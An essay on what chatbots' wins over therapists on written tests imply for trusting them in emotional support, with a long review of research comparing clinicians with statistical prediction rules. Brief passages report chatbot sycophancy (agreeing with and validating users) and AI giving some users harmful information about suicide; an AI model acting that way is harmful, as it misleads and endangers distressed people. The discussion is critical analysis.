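# What beating human professionals on tests implies for trusting AI in emotional support roles

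## The claim, and the steps between a test score and trust

An emotional support role involves helping distressed people through conversation, whether by keeping them company, counselling them or treating a mental disorder. Until recently only people did this work. Millions now also take their troubles to chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), and researchers have started to compare the chatbots' replies with those of trained professionals. The chatbots have often done better, outscoring therapists on written tests and in some blind ratings of whole therapy sessions. *AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster, 2026) cites experiments in which judges who did not know the source preferred AI replies to experts' advice.

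A health service might take a chatbot's win over professionals on a test as a reason to offer the chatbot to people, to let it work without a therapist, or to reduce human checks on it. Each decision is riskier than the one before, and evidence good enough for offering the chatbot may be far too weak for letting it work without a therapist.

### What the work involves

Companionship carries the least immediate risk of these roles. One clumsy reply from a companion app does a lonely person little harm, but harm can build slowly. *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* (Torous and Cipriani, 2025) describes a growing worry about users who become attached to a chatbot and suffer when the company changes or withdraws it. Coaching deals with a particular problem, such as poor sleep or a quarrel with a sister. Bad advice can do damage, but the person can usually weigh it against what they know of their own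 life.

Treatment aims to relieve a disorder such as depression, often through cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured course of sessions to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The therapist has to assess the client, keep to a plan for weeks or months and notice when the plan is failing. A client who gets poor treatment loses that time and may decide that therapy does not work for them.

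Conversation is only part of crisis response for people who may be about to kill themselves or are losing touch with reality, and a system that only produces text cannot do the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026), a report by a work group of American psychologists, lists the clinician's other duties: contacting the local emergency department or ambulance service, completing whatever forms the region requires, and complying with confidentiality law throughout.

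A clinic can send these people to different staff. A general-purpose chatbot receives them all through the same text box, and a conversation can pass from small talk to a suicide plan in one message. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to the Australian Psychological Society. Some firms try to keep such users out. Torous and Cipriani mention a company with a model built for therapy that tells people in crisis they are not allowed to use it.

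### LLMs, and how many people confide in them

An LLM is trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. It composes each reply as it goes, so it can respond to things nobody scripted, unlike older chatbots that led users through a fixed tree of questions. Cooper and colleagues warn that fluency is not evidence of soundness, and that LLMs can make recommendations that sound plausible but are wrong for the patient. They also claim that LLMs have no internal understanding of what they write, which is much more contested, but their warning doesn't depend on it. Anyone can quickly see that a reply is well written, but judging whether it is right for a particular person takes longer and sometimes can't be done from the reply alone.

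OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Estimates of how many people want emotional support from such systems depend heavily on who asks and how. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users, with an average of about 27%. That average mixes surveys that report a share of AI users with surveys that report a share of everybody, so it is less precise than it looks. Polls that verified who was answering averaged 19%, compared with 36% for online polls that did not.

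Between a fifth and a third of adult chatbot users seem to turn to AI for emotional support or mental health advice, based on two careful US surveys and a third study. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. About half of American adults use chatbots at all, so this is around a fifth of users. A week later, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked a broader question and found that 16% of adults, or closer to a third of users, had got mental health information or advice from AI in the past year. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study that found such use among nearly a third of adults who use generative AI, and almost half of those users who are in severe psychological distress.

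Estimates for young people vary more. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share (19.8%) had received professional counselling, and 63% of the chatbot users had told nobody. But in a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, described in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026), only 2.7% used chatbots for that purpose. The English students were younger on the whole, and "mental health support" is a narrower thing to admit to than seeking advice when stressed. These differences probably explain much of the gap.

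### Five steps from a score to less supervision

People tend to argue from a test win to trust in one sentence: the AI beat the therapists, so it should be allowed to do the job. The full argument has five steps.

1. The system scores higher than professionals on a test.
2. It is more competent at the work.
3. Its clients do better.
4. They still do better in ordinary use, outside a study.
5. It therefore needs less human supervision.

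An invented example shows how a system can pass the first of these steps and fail a later one. A company gives its chatbot and twenty therapists the same fifty written cases, and psychologists score each reply out of ten without knowing who wrote it. The chatbot averages 8.1 and the therapists 6.9. In one case, a woman fears that her headache is a brain tumour. The chatbot acknowledges her fear, explains that most headaches are harmless and offers a breathing exercise. The typical therapist writes a shorter, less comforting reply, asking how often she has checked this week and whether she could leave the next worry alone until morning. The psychologists prefer the chatbot's reply, and as a single reply it may well be the better one.

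Then a real client with the same fear starts using the chatbot. Each reassurance helps for an hour, then the doubt comes back and she asks again. By the third month she is writing to it four times a night. Therapists who treat health anxiety try to cut down on reassurance for this reason. The chatbot won the test fairly and would win it again, because the test didn't measure what happened after the reply.

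Even a capable system can fail this way if people like it. Cooper and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and validate their users. In the RAND survey, 92% of the young users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers cautioned that flattery might explain this result.

Schuster's paper separates some of the same steps from a technical perspective, sorting systems into five levels. The lowest is exam knowledge. The next three are using a single technique well within one conversation, staying coherent over weeks of sessions, and handling most of a course of treatment with a therapist on call. A system at the top level could carry out complete therapy alone. Schuster argues that even then, technical ability would not guarantee that patients recover as well as they do with a person. Unlike a passenger in a self-driving car, a patient has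 to do much of the work, and programmes with a human guide have tended to get better results than those without one, though newer research makes that gap less clear-cut. Ordinary use is also harder than a study, where staff usually screen out people who are too ill, remind the rest to log in and step in when someone gets worse. Someone who downloads an app at home may get none of this.

Professions license people partly by examination, even though the exam differs from the job, and this is a decent argument for giving the test more weight. But licensing exams can leave some abilities untested because human candidates have a great deal in common. Someone who can explain how to assess suicide risk can generally also remember next week what the client said, so the exam doesn't have to test memory. An LLM may not have the same combination of abilities. It might write a better case analysis than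 a professor and still forget what the client said between sessions. Trainee therapists also spend a long time under supervision, however well they did in their exams.

A useful system does not have to meet the steps in order, either. If a trial shows that clients' symptoms improve, the system's score on written cases hardly matters. Torous and Cipriani raise the possibility that some people benefit from talking to any chatbot, whether or not it offers therapy. If so, a chatbot could be worth having even if it scored below therapists on every test.

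Even if all the earlier steps hold, it doesn't follow that supervision can be reduced. A test or trial compares the system with a professional, or with whatever else the clients would have had. The case for supervision depends on how the system performs alone compared with how it performs when a person checks it, and that person may catch errors or introduce them. Average scores are a poor guide here because a system could respond disastrously to a rare, high-risk user with little effect on its mean. OpenAI's estimate implies that fewer than one in 500 of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning.

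### Better than whom

"Better than professionals" is also vague about the comparison, which could be with a skilled therapist, the average therapist a person could get, or, in a careless headline, no help at all.

The strongest claim is that an AI system beats skilled therapists, and it is the only one that would give a client who already has a good therapist a reason to switch. Testing it requires a fair comparison. Torous and Cipriani cite Microsoft's announcement that its newest models were four times superior to clinicians, but the clinicians in that comparison could not use the internet or consult colleagues. Few patients will ever see a doctor working under those conditions. For most health service decisions, the relevant comparison is with the average available therapist, who has a full caseload and perhaps a wait of some months before the first appointment. Therapists differ in skill,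 so a system could beat the average one and still be worse than the therapists many clients already have.

Trials that compare a chatbot with no help usually use a waiting list, where half the volunteers get the chatbot now and the other half get it later. Torous and Cipriani criticize a widely noticed trial of a therapy chatbot for using this design, since almost anything beats a waiting list. Their objection is right if the claim is that the chatbot rivals therapists. But a large share of the world's people have no prospect of seeing a therapist, and for them the real alternative is no help. WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025) gives a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. A country with that many workers and the world's average rate of illness would have more than 900 people with a disorder for each worker. Schuster notes that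 in a survey of 2,000 people in Ukraine, 3.9% had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist and 2.8% had turned to an LLM for psychological support. Scarcity exists in rich countries too. KFF found that 30% of uninsured American adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of the insured.

Many users do have other help. Nearly all the English students who used chatbots for support were also getting it from friends, family or services, and in the RAND survey young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to use a chatbot. For these users, evidence that a chatbot is better than a waiting list is not a strong reason to use one. A chatbot could also leave someone worse off than no help would. In one British survey that Bodner and colleagues include, 11% of people who had used AI for mental health support said that it gave them harmful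 information about suicide.

The case for offering a chatbot is strongest where there are no therapists, but those places also have nobody to check its conversations. Requiring a clinician to oversee every exchange would amount to banning chatbots there.

### Judgement, rules and criteria

Decades before LLMs existed, psychologists were arguing about whether to trust a procedure that outscores an expert. They argued mostly about statistical rules, but their terms also apply to LLMs. Suppose a clinic wants to predict which new clients will drop out before their fourth session. A therapist could read the intake notes and judge who will drop out. This is clinical judgement, a conclusion that an expert reaches by combining information in their head. The term also covers experts outside clinics, such as a parole officer assessing a prisoner. The clinic could instead use its records of 2,000 past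 clients to measure how age, distance from the clinic and earlier missed appointments were related to dropping out, then fix a formula and apply it to every new client. This is an actuarial method, a fixed rule whose conclusions rest on measured relations between data and outcomes.

To find out which does better, the clinic needs a criterion, the outcome or standard against which it scores both. Here the criterion is whether the client came to the fourth session, which the clinic can check without relying on anyone's opinion. No similar fact establishes whether a reply is comforting, so tests of emotional support often use raters' opinions as the criterion. A trial uses a symptom questionnaire. A health service monitoring a chatbot in ordinary use would also want to count the people who stopped using it and the people it harmed. A system can rank first by one of these criteria and last by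 another, and only a study that measures both can show how closely they are related.

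## Studies comparing experts with statistical rules

Comparisons like the one at that imaginary clinic date back at least to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons. He already knew which of them had broken parole. He took 21 facts from their files, such as the type of offence, the length of the sentence and the prisoner's age, and gave a point for each fact associated with a below-average rate of violations, so a higher score meant a lower predicted risk. Prison psychiatrists had also made forecasts, with all 21 facts available to them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no earlier comparison of the two ways of predicting behaviour.

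The psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at forecasting success. When they expected a prisoner to keep to parole, one was right 85% of the time and another 80%, compared with 76% for the count. They were much worse at forecasting failure, where they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. These figures come from Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces at length. Meehl pointed out that the psychiatrists could leave out cases they found doubtful, while the count had to cover everyone, so if anything the percentages overstate the psychiatrists' accuracy.

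Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, had gathered all the comparisons he could find. There were between 16 and 20, depending on how strictly one counted, and in all but one the statistical forecasts were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate. The exception rested on inflated statistics, and Grove and Meehl say it should have counted as a tie. Meehl was still wary of generalizing. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis. Some included little information about the clinicians' skill, and only five scored each clinician separately, so an outstanding one could have gone unnoticed in the rest.

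Some of these comparisons were close. Theodore Sarbin had a clerk put the school rank and aptitude score of 162 new students into an equation that forecast their grades. Counsellors made their own forecasts using the same two numbers, plus personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. For women, both sets of forecasts correlated with actual grades at about 0.70, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. For men, the correlation was 0.45 for the equation and 0.35 for the counsellors. Grove and Meehl call the gap for men significant, but Meehl had found no significant difference between the methods in 1954, and with only 73 men that seems the safer reading. Either way, the counsellors were no more accurate than the equation, despite the interview and extra paperwork.

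In other studies, the rule won by a wide margin. In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting which patients with schizophrenia would recover after electroshock therapy. It combined 30 items from the patient's history and psychiatric examination, including some as vague as whether the patient had an "oral-erotic" or "anal-erotic" character. Wittman set the weights by judgement, guided by earlier studies. Across the 343 patients in Grove and Meehl's table, the scale predicted the right outcome category for about 81%, and the hospital's psychiatrists did so for about 45%. Hospital staff also judged the outcomes, which probably helped the psychiatrists.

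### What makes a comparison fair

Meehl set two main conditions for these comparisons. The expert and the rule must predict from the same data, and the rule's score must not result from coincidences in the cases researchers used to build it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl restated these conditions in a 1989 article in *Science* and again in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993).

A formula built from a small sample can fit coincidences. If a clinic records 20 facts about each of 40 clients, some combination of them will match the dropouts by luck. Perhaps five of the clients who left had Tuesday appointments and lived north of the river. A formula based on that would fit those 40 clients well but fail on the next 40. Researchers usually guard against this by testing the formula on new cases. They can also give every fact the same weight, or use so many cases that luck hardly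 matters. Burgess tested his rule on the same parolees he had used to build it, but he gave each fact equal points and had 3,000 cases, and Grove and Meehl consider the resulting inflation in accuracy negligible.

Most researchers have guarded against coincidence. They have failed far more often to give the clinician and the formula the same data, usually because the clinician got extra information, as in Sarbin's study. Dawes and colleagues could find no study in which the clinician had only part of the formula's information. When the formula wins even though the clinician had more information, the evidence for the formula is stronger.

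A clinician's win over a formula is harder to interpret when the clinician had more information. In a 1989 study, an intensive care specialist made better predictions than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories. Dawes and colleagues reply that the formula might have won if it had included what the specialist noticed, and they mention that a later version, APACHE-III, did beat such judgements. This is a good defence if the question is whether people or formulas are better at combining a given set of facts. It is less useful to a hospital choosing between the formula it has and the doctor on the ward, because the doctor would have the extra information in practice.

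### Psychosis, brain damage and cancer

In the 1950s Meehl chose a diagnostic task that ought to have suited clinicians. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long questionnaire that produces a profile of scores on scales such as paranoia and hysteria. Psychologists who used it believed that psychotic and neurotic patients differed in the pattern of the whole profile. A formula that just added up scores should miss such a pattern. Meehl collected the profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, about half of them diagnosed with psychosis, and had 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience rate every profile.

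The rule tested against them used only five scores. It added the scales for lying, paranoia and schizophrenia, subtracted those for hysteria and psychasthenia (roughly, anxiety and obsession), and classed the patient as psychotic if the result was 45 or more. It got 70% of the 861 new profiles right. The 1989 *Science* article puts the average judge at 62% and the best at 67%. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports the same comparison as correlations with the hospital's diagnosis: 0.44 for the rule, 0.39 for the best judge and 0.28 for the typical one.

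Results varied somewhat across the seven pooled samples. The rule beat the typical judge in six of them and lost narrowly in the other. In three samples, the best judge beat the rule. But the best judge changed from one sample to the next, so a hospital could not have known in advance whom to trust.

The criterion was also imperfect, because it was the opinion of other clinicians. Goldberg marks only three of the samples as "uncontaminated", which in this kind of research usually means that the clinicians making the diagnosis had not seen the test. If they had, the test would partly be predicting diagnoses that were based on it. In the three uncontaminated samples, the typical judge's correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.20 and the rule's from 0.27 to 0.46, so contamination does not explain the rule's lead.

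Leli and Filskov (1984), in *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, had a firmer criterion. They took the intelligence tests of 12 people whose brain damage doctors had confirmed through medical tests, surgery or autopsy, and of 12 people with no such damage. Their formula asked whether a person's IQ was lower than one would expect from their education, and from their occupation. It classified 20 of the 24 correctly, or 83%. Five psychologists, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience in this kind of assessment, had all the subtest scores to work from and got 58%. Five interns got 63%. (These are their results before the researchers showed them the formula's answers.)

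Leli and Filskov's scoring put the humans at a disadvantage, because it credited a group with a correct answer only when at least four of its five members gave it. A group whose members were each right 75% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would score only 63%. But the formula also did better than all five psychologists and four of the five interns when they were scored individually, and it tied with the other intern.

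The small sample is a more serious weakness. The formula was right about six more people than the experienced group was, and its 83% came from an earlier study of the same 24 people. The researchers had not built the formula on these people, so the test was legitimate, but they knew the formula's score before the comparison began. A later study using a different version of the intelligence test, on healthy older people and people with Alzheimer's-type dementia, got comparable results for the formula.

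In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease (a cancer), pathologists examined slides of patients' biopsies, rated each one on nine features they thought relevant, and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. But a formula that combined the nine separate ratings modestly predicted survival, as Dawes and colleagues describe. The pathologists had identified useful information on the slides but had not combined it well in their overall ratings.

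Meehl's book describes a similar case from social work, which is closer to emotional support. Skilled readers studied notes from clients' first interviews and rated several fairly complex features of each case. A crude formula combining those ratings correlated at 0.52 with the clients' later improvement in 47 new cases. When the researchers asked the same readers to predict directly who would improve, their predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another.

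### The pooled record

William Grove and colleagues later combined the literature in a meta-analysis, summarized by Grove and Meehl in 1996 and published in full in 2000. They looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human predictions about health or behaviour with those of a mechanical rule, meaning any fixed procedure that always gives the same answer for the same data. This definition covers both actuarial methods and arbitrary cut-off scores. They excluded studies in which the human and mechanical predictions were about different people, and some in which clinicians could skip hard cases.

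This left 136 studies. Grove's team counted one side as better only if the gap in accuracy was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the rule was better in 64 studies (47%), the clinicians were better in 8 (6%), and the two were about even in the other 64. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl suspect those results came from a mixture of chance and clinicians having extra information. Clinicians' experience and length of training made little difference to how they fared.

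Statistical rules tied with experts in as many studies as they won. Grove and Meehl think it fair to credit ties to the rule, because a formula usually costs less than a psychologist. That is reasonable if the psychologist is needed only to make a forecast.

In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis, limited to predictions by mental health practitioners. Across 67 studies from 56 years of research, statistical methods were again somewhat more accurate. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 results, the gain in accuracy was 13%. If a clinician is right 60 times in 100, a method with that advantage would be right about 68 times. The size of the advantage depended on the type of prediction, the source of the data and the amount of information available.

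The rules have less of an advantage in medical diagnosis. Researchers have made few direct comparisons, and diagnostic rules have rarely outperformed doctors. More often, one side missed fewer cases of disease and the other wrongly suspected disease in fewer healthy people. Much of this difference probably reflects caution rather than skill.

A rule can also beat the experts while predicting badly. Interviewers for Pennsylvania's parole board rated prisoners in 1977 and 1978 on their prospects and risk of future crime, and researchers then followed the released prisoners for a year. About a quarter failed on parole. According to Dawes and colleagues, no rating had a correlation above 0.06 with any outcome. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules reached 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes. The formula did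 better mainly because the ratings were close to worthless, and neither is a strong basis for deciding about someone's liberty. Nobody can predict some of what affects the outcome, such as which old friends a parolee runs into in the first days after release.

### Why the rules did better

A psychologist may judge the same profile differently on a good day and a bad one, while a formula always gives the same answer. Goldberg attributes the psychologist's inconsistency to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. Random variation of this sort can only lower accuracy.

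To measure how much inconsistency hurt judges' accuracy, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted each judge's ratings of the MMPI profiles from the test scores, without using the patients' real diagnoses. The equation applied the judge's own policy consistently, but it left out any subtle insight that simple adding up can't express, so it could have been more or less accurate than the judge. On average, the equations were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.31 with the real diagnoses, against 0.28 for the judges.

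A formula from earlier research on judgement shows where the difference comes from:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $R_e$ is how well the best linear equation predicts the diagnosis, and $R_s$ is how well a linear equation predicts the judge's answers. $G$ is how closely those two equations agree. $C$ is how much the judge's departures from their own equation pick up something the best equation misses, so it measures the useful part of intuition. The accuracy of the copy is $G R_e$.

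For the typical judge, Goldberg reports values of 0.68 for $G$, 0.46 for $R_e$, 0.77 for $R_s$ and 0.08 for $C$. The copy therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Departing from their own policy lowered the judges' score by about 0.07 relative to the copy's, and insight that the copies lacked raised it by a little under 0.05, which was not enough to offset the inconsistency.

Inconsistency explains only a small part of the rule's lead on this task, however, as the full range of results makes clear.

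| Source of the prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| Best possible linear equation | 0.46 |
| The five-score rule | 0.44 |
| Average of all 29 judges' ratings | 0.35 |
| Copy of the typical judge | 0.31 |
| Typical judge | 0.28 |

Making the typical judge perfectly consistent closes 0.03 of the 0.16 gap. Averaging the judgments of 29 people, which also cancels out much of the random error, closes less than half of it. Most of the remaining gap comes from the judges giving too much weight to some scores and too little to others.

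A rule can work well with rough weights. The five-score rule only adds or subtracts each score, yet it comes within 0.02 of the best possible equation. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) argues that even equations with random weights outperform real judges, as long as each weight has the right sign. Grove and Meehl found that carefully fitted weights worked best, but they would not expect the advantage to be large. Judges seem to do worse because they give weight to things that don't matter and change their weights from case to case.

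Many experts have little chance to correct such mistakes with practice because they rarely find out whether they were right. Goldberg imagines a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges from a telephone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist notes past attempts and whether the caller has a weapon, but only occasionally learns what happened afterwards. Years of this work can make psychologists more confident without making them more accurate. Among the experienced psychologists whom Leli and Filskov tested, the correlation between confidence in an answer and its correctness averaged only 0.13. By contrast, someone building a formula from 2,000 closed cases can see all the outcomes at once.

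### What the record supports

Organizations should use a formula by default to make predictions wherever they have past cases with known outcomes and can record the relevant facts consistently. Clinicians who want to overrule it should have evidence that they do better on the task in question. The formula's advantage is usually modest, but it recurs across many kinds of prediction, and formulas cost little to run. A counselling service could sensibly use one to forecast which clients will drop out, if it first tested the formula on its own clients.

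In the 1970s, the University of Oregon's psychology department adopted a cut-off score for screening graduate applicants. Robyn Dawes had found that grades alone predicted success in graduate school better than the admissions committee did. He also found that a cut-off would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected and none of those it accepted. Before the department adopted the cut-off, he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above it, then slipped in some from below who seemed to have special strengths. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated those applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. This showed that the cut-off agreed with the committee, but not that the rejected applicants would have done badly. Still, Dawes had tested the rule on new applicants in the department that would use it, and the committee continued to choose among everyone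 above the cut-off.

People also still had to make the observations. Einhorn's formula could not be used until a pathologist had examined the slide, and the social work formula likewise depended on skilled readers. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that almost every input to a statistical model involves some human perception and coding.

None of these studies had a machine conduct therapy. The closest they came was forecasting which patients would improve under treatment delivered by people, as Wittman's scale did. A forecast affects a patient only if somebody acts on it, whereas a therapist's reply is part of the treatment and can help or harm the client immediately. The studies cover one part of a therapist's work, judging what is likely to happen to a client, and critics have questioned whether they tested even that under realistic conditions.

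## The dispute over artificial and selected tasks

Critics of the studies in which formulas beat clinicians at forecasting rarely disputed the calculations. They objected that the tasks were artificial, that the clinicians were not experts, or that researchers had picked problems that suit formulas. The same objections apply when a chatbot outscores therapists on written cases. For forecasts, the evidence addresses the objections about artificial tasks and inexpert clinicians fairly well, but it addresses the objection about selected problems only in part.

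### Artificial tasks and missing interviews

Some of the tasks used to test professionals have low ecological validity, meaning that the test conditions barely resemble those in which people will use the skill. In Meehl's study, 29 psychologists tried to tell psychosis from neurosis using only a profile of test scores, whereas a psychologist in a clinic normally meets the patient. The participants also had to spread their ratings over an 11-step scale in a fixed bell-shaped pattern, which clinicians don't do in practice. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) includes a more artificial experiment, in which people estimated the "value" of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness, and the experimenters had made up the formula for that value.

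If clinicians learn a lot from meeting someone, studies without an interview underestimate their accuracy. Jack Sawyer's 1966 review in *Psychological Bulletin* therefore separated how researchers had collected the information from how they had combined it. Seventeen of his comparisons included an interview, and statistical combination still came out ahead overall. Sawyer thought clinicians might contribute most by turning their interview impressions into ratings that a formula could use.

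One of the studies in Meehl's 1954 book suggests how little an interview could add. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Melton had 14 counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 new college students, each forecast made straight after a talk with the student lasting 45 minutes to an hour. Melton's equation used two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score. The counsellors had both, along with an English test, a checklist of the student's problems and a four-page personal inventory. The equation's average error was still significantly smaller. Eleven of the counsellors were less accurate than the equation, and the other three beat it by margins that could easily have been luck.

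Other researchers avoided artificial tasks by checking judgements that professionals had already made at work. Grove and Meehl describe psychiatrists who forecast recovery from electroshock therapy at the hospital's own diagnostic conference before treatment began. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated at only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same people as students. Adding up the applicants' measurements with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. One dean was unimpressed by a similar comparison, between correlations of about 0.4 and 0.2, and wrote that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in outcomes and the committee for 4%, and that chance probably decides much of the rest.

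Real decisions have a drawback as evidence, though, because they often determine whose outcomes can be studied. The Oregon faculty could rate only students whom the committee had admitted, and the researchers in Pennsylvania could follow only prisoners who had been released. A committee that is good at spotting hopeless applicants rejects them, so that success is not reflected in the correlation. This usually lowers the committee's score more than the formula's, because the committee's ratings decided who stayed in the sample. Melton's study avoids this problem because the counsellors' forecasts did not determine who enrolled. Together, the two kinds of study make it unlikely that artificial conditions explain the formulas' lead in forecasting. In therapy, however, an interview does more than supply facts for a forecast.

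### Whether the clinicians were experts

Melton's counsellors were graduate students, some only in their second year. Meehl himself had doubts about some of the clinicians in the early studies, and saw no reason to accept the guesses of "an otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician" as a fair sample of clinical judgement.

Better-qualified people did not do much better. Four of the five counsellors in Sarbin's study of student grades had doctorates, and the equation at least matched them. In 1936, three members of the freshman dean's office at Harvard, who presumably knew as well as anybody how Harvard freshmen fared, forecast the grades of 100 new students. They had the two scores used in the equation, plus letters of recommendation and the students' own statements. Their forecasts and the equation's all had correlations in the 0.60s with the actual grades. The equation came second of the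 four, too close behind the best human for the difference to be meaningful.

Across the 136 studies that Grove's team pooled, the judges ranged from people with no relevant experience to medical subspecialists, and experience made little or no difference to how well they did against the rules. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 bank loan officers, who should be good at recognizing companies about to fail, tried to predict bankruptcies. Dawes compared their predictions with those from a single ratio, a company's assets to its liabilities. Nine loan officers beat the ratio, three tied with it and 31 did worse.

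A critic can always say that a better expert would have won. A university vice-president once told Dawes that his research proved only that he had used poor judges. Some individuals did beat simple rules, including nine of Libby's 43 judges, but in a group that size a few will come out ahead by luck. Meehl wanted a study that followed clinicians over time to see whether the good ones stayed good. Without one, a hospital can't tell whether its most accurate forecaster is skilled or lucky. Grove and Meehl call it narcissism when clinicians assume that the results don't apply to them personally, and they tell such clinicians to keep a record of their own predictions.

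Experience is an imperfect measure of expertise, however, when experts rarely find out which of their forecasts came true. In the ellipse experiment, the judges learned the right answer after every trial. Their estimates reached a correlation of 0.84 with the true values, far higher than any the clinicians achieved. An equally weighted sum of the three features still did better, at 0.97. Feedback probably accounts for some of the judges' success, but the task was also much more predictable than a human life.

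The second objection therefore fails for the forecasts that researchers tested. These studies did not measure how well anyone conducted a session, so experienced therapists may still be better than beginners at therapy.

### Tasks chosen to suit formulas

Robert Holt, a psychologist at New York University, made a more fundamental objection in *Clinical and Statistical Prediction* (1958). He argued that combining the data is only the last step in a prediction. Before that, someone must work out what success in the job or treatment involves, decide which qualities it depends on, find ways to measure them and try the measures out. The builders of a formula had usually done this work, but the clinicians competing against it often had not and were guessing at an outcome they had never studied, from information someone else had chosen. Holt called this naive clinical prediction. He thought formulas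 should be compared with sophisticated clinical prediction, in which clinicians prepare as carefully as the statistician does and then use their judgement to combine the data.

Holt's evidence came from a Menninger Foundation project in Kansas on selecting doctors for psychiatric training. Clinicians who used the sophisticated method predicted supervisors' later ratings of the trainees better than those who used the naive method. This is good evidence that preparation helps, but it doesn't show that prepared clinicians would beat a formula given the same preparation.

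In 1970 Holt returned to the subject with an article whose subtitle asked whether clinical psychology was worthwhile. He thought it was, largely because clinicians spend most of their time trying to understand and help people, and their skill at forecasting grades or parole violations is weak evidence of how well they do that. His objection concerns the selection of tasks. A contest can be fair to both sides on every case and still mislead if the task favoured the winner.

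In *When Clinical Description Becomes Statistical Prediction* (2004), Drew Westen and Joel Weinberger accepted that formulas usually combine data better than people do. But "clinical" can describe either the person who makes an observation or an informal way of combining observations, and the studies comparing clinicians with formulas tested only the second. A formula's win is therefore little evidence of whether a clinician can correctly observe, say, that a patient becomes cold whenever someone gets close to him. Westen and Weinberger proposed that clinicians record such observations on standard scales so that researchers could combine them statistically.

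Some evidence suggests that clinicians can do this well. *Agreement Between Clinician and Patient Ratings of Adaptive Functioning and Developmental History* cites a study in which clinicians rated how well patients were functioning in general, in relationships and at work. Their agreement with one another was between 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. Raters can agree and all be wrong, so a more persuasive result in the same article is that clinicians' estimates of patients' general intelligence correlated at 0.70 with the patients' scores on a full IQ test.

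Meehl's side had little reason to object to this. Grove and Meehl say that a formula may include a skilled clinician's rating, or a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn", and Wittman's successful scale consisted largely of such impressions. The two sides more or less agreed that people should make the observations and formulas should combine them, but they disagreed about how much of clinical work consists of combining observations.

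Grove and Meehl think much of clinical work depends on prediction. To the complaint that clinicians want to change behaviour and not merely predict it, they answer that nobody can choose a treatment without predicting what it will do. Even a therapist who stays silent for a moment, or challenges a client's belief, does so expecting that this usually works. Their logic is sound, but it doesn't show how well therapists choose what to say next compared with another method. Testing that would have required a rival method for choosing, and in 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no attempt even to have a computer analyse a patient's words from moment to moment and signal to the therapist. They called the idea science fiction and set it aside as outside the kind of prediction they were discussing.

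### The universe of tasks

Dawes and colleagues answer the charge of selection by treating the studies as a sample of all judgement tasks. They present comparisons from ten areas as representative, but admit that nobody knows what the full set of tasks contains. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further. They conclude from the literature that, for problems of social prediction, a statistical rule using the same evidence as a human expert will be at least as reliable, and typically more so.

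The sample is varied. In 1954 Meehl worried that nearly all the studies predicted one of three things, but by 1996 that was no longer true. The 136 studies contained 617 separate comparisons, on matters as different as medical diagnosis, adjustment to army life and the bankruptcy of firms. Researchers also did not always pick tasks that favoured formulas. Meehl chose the psychosis task because it seemed to suit clinicians. Dawes adds that people who expected other judges, outcomes or time spans to reverse the results had failed to produce an example in 25 years.

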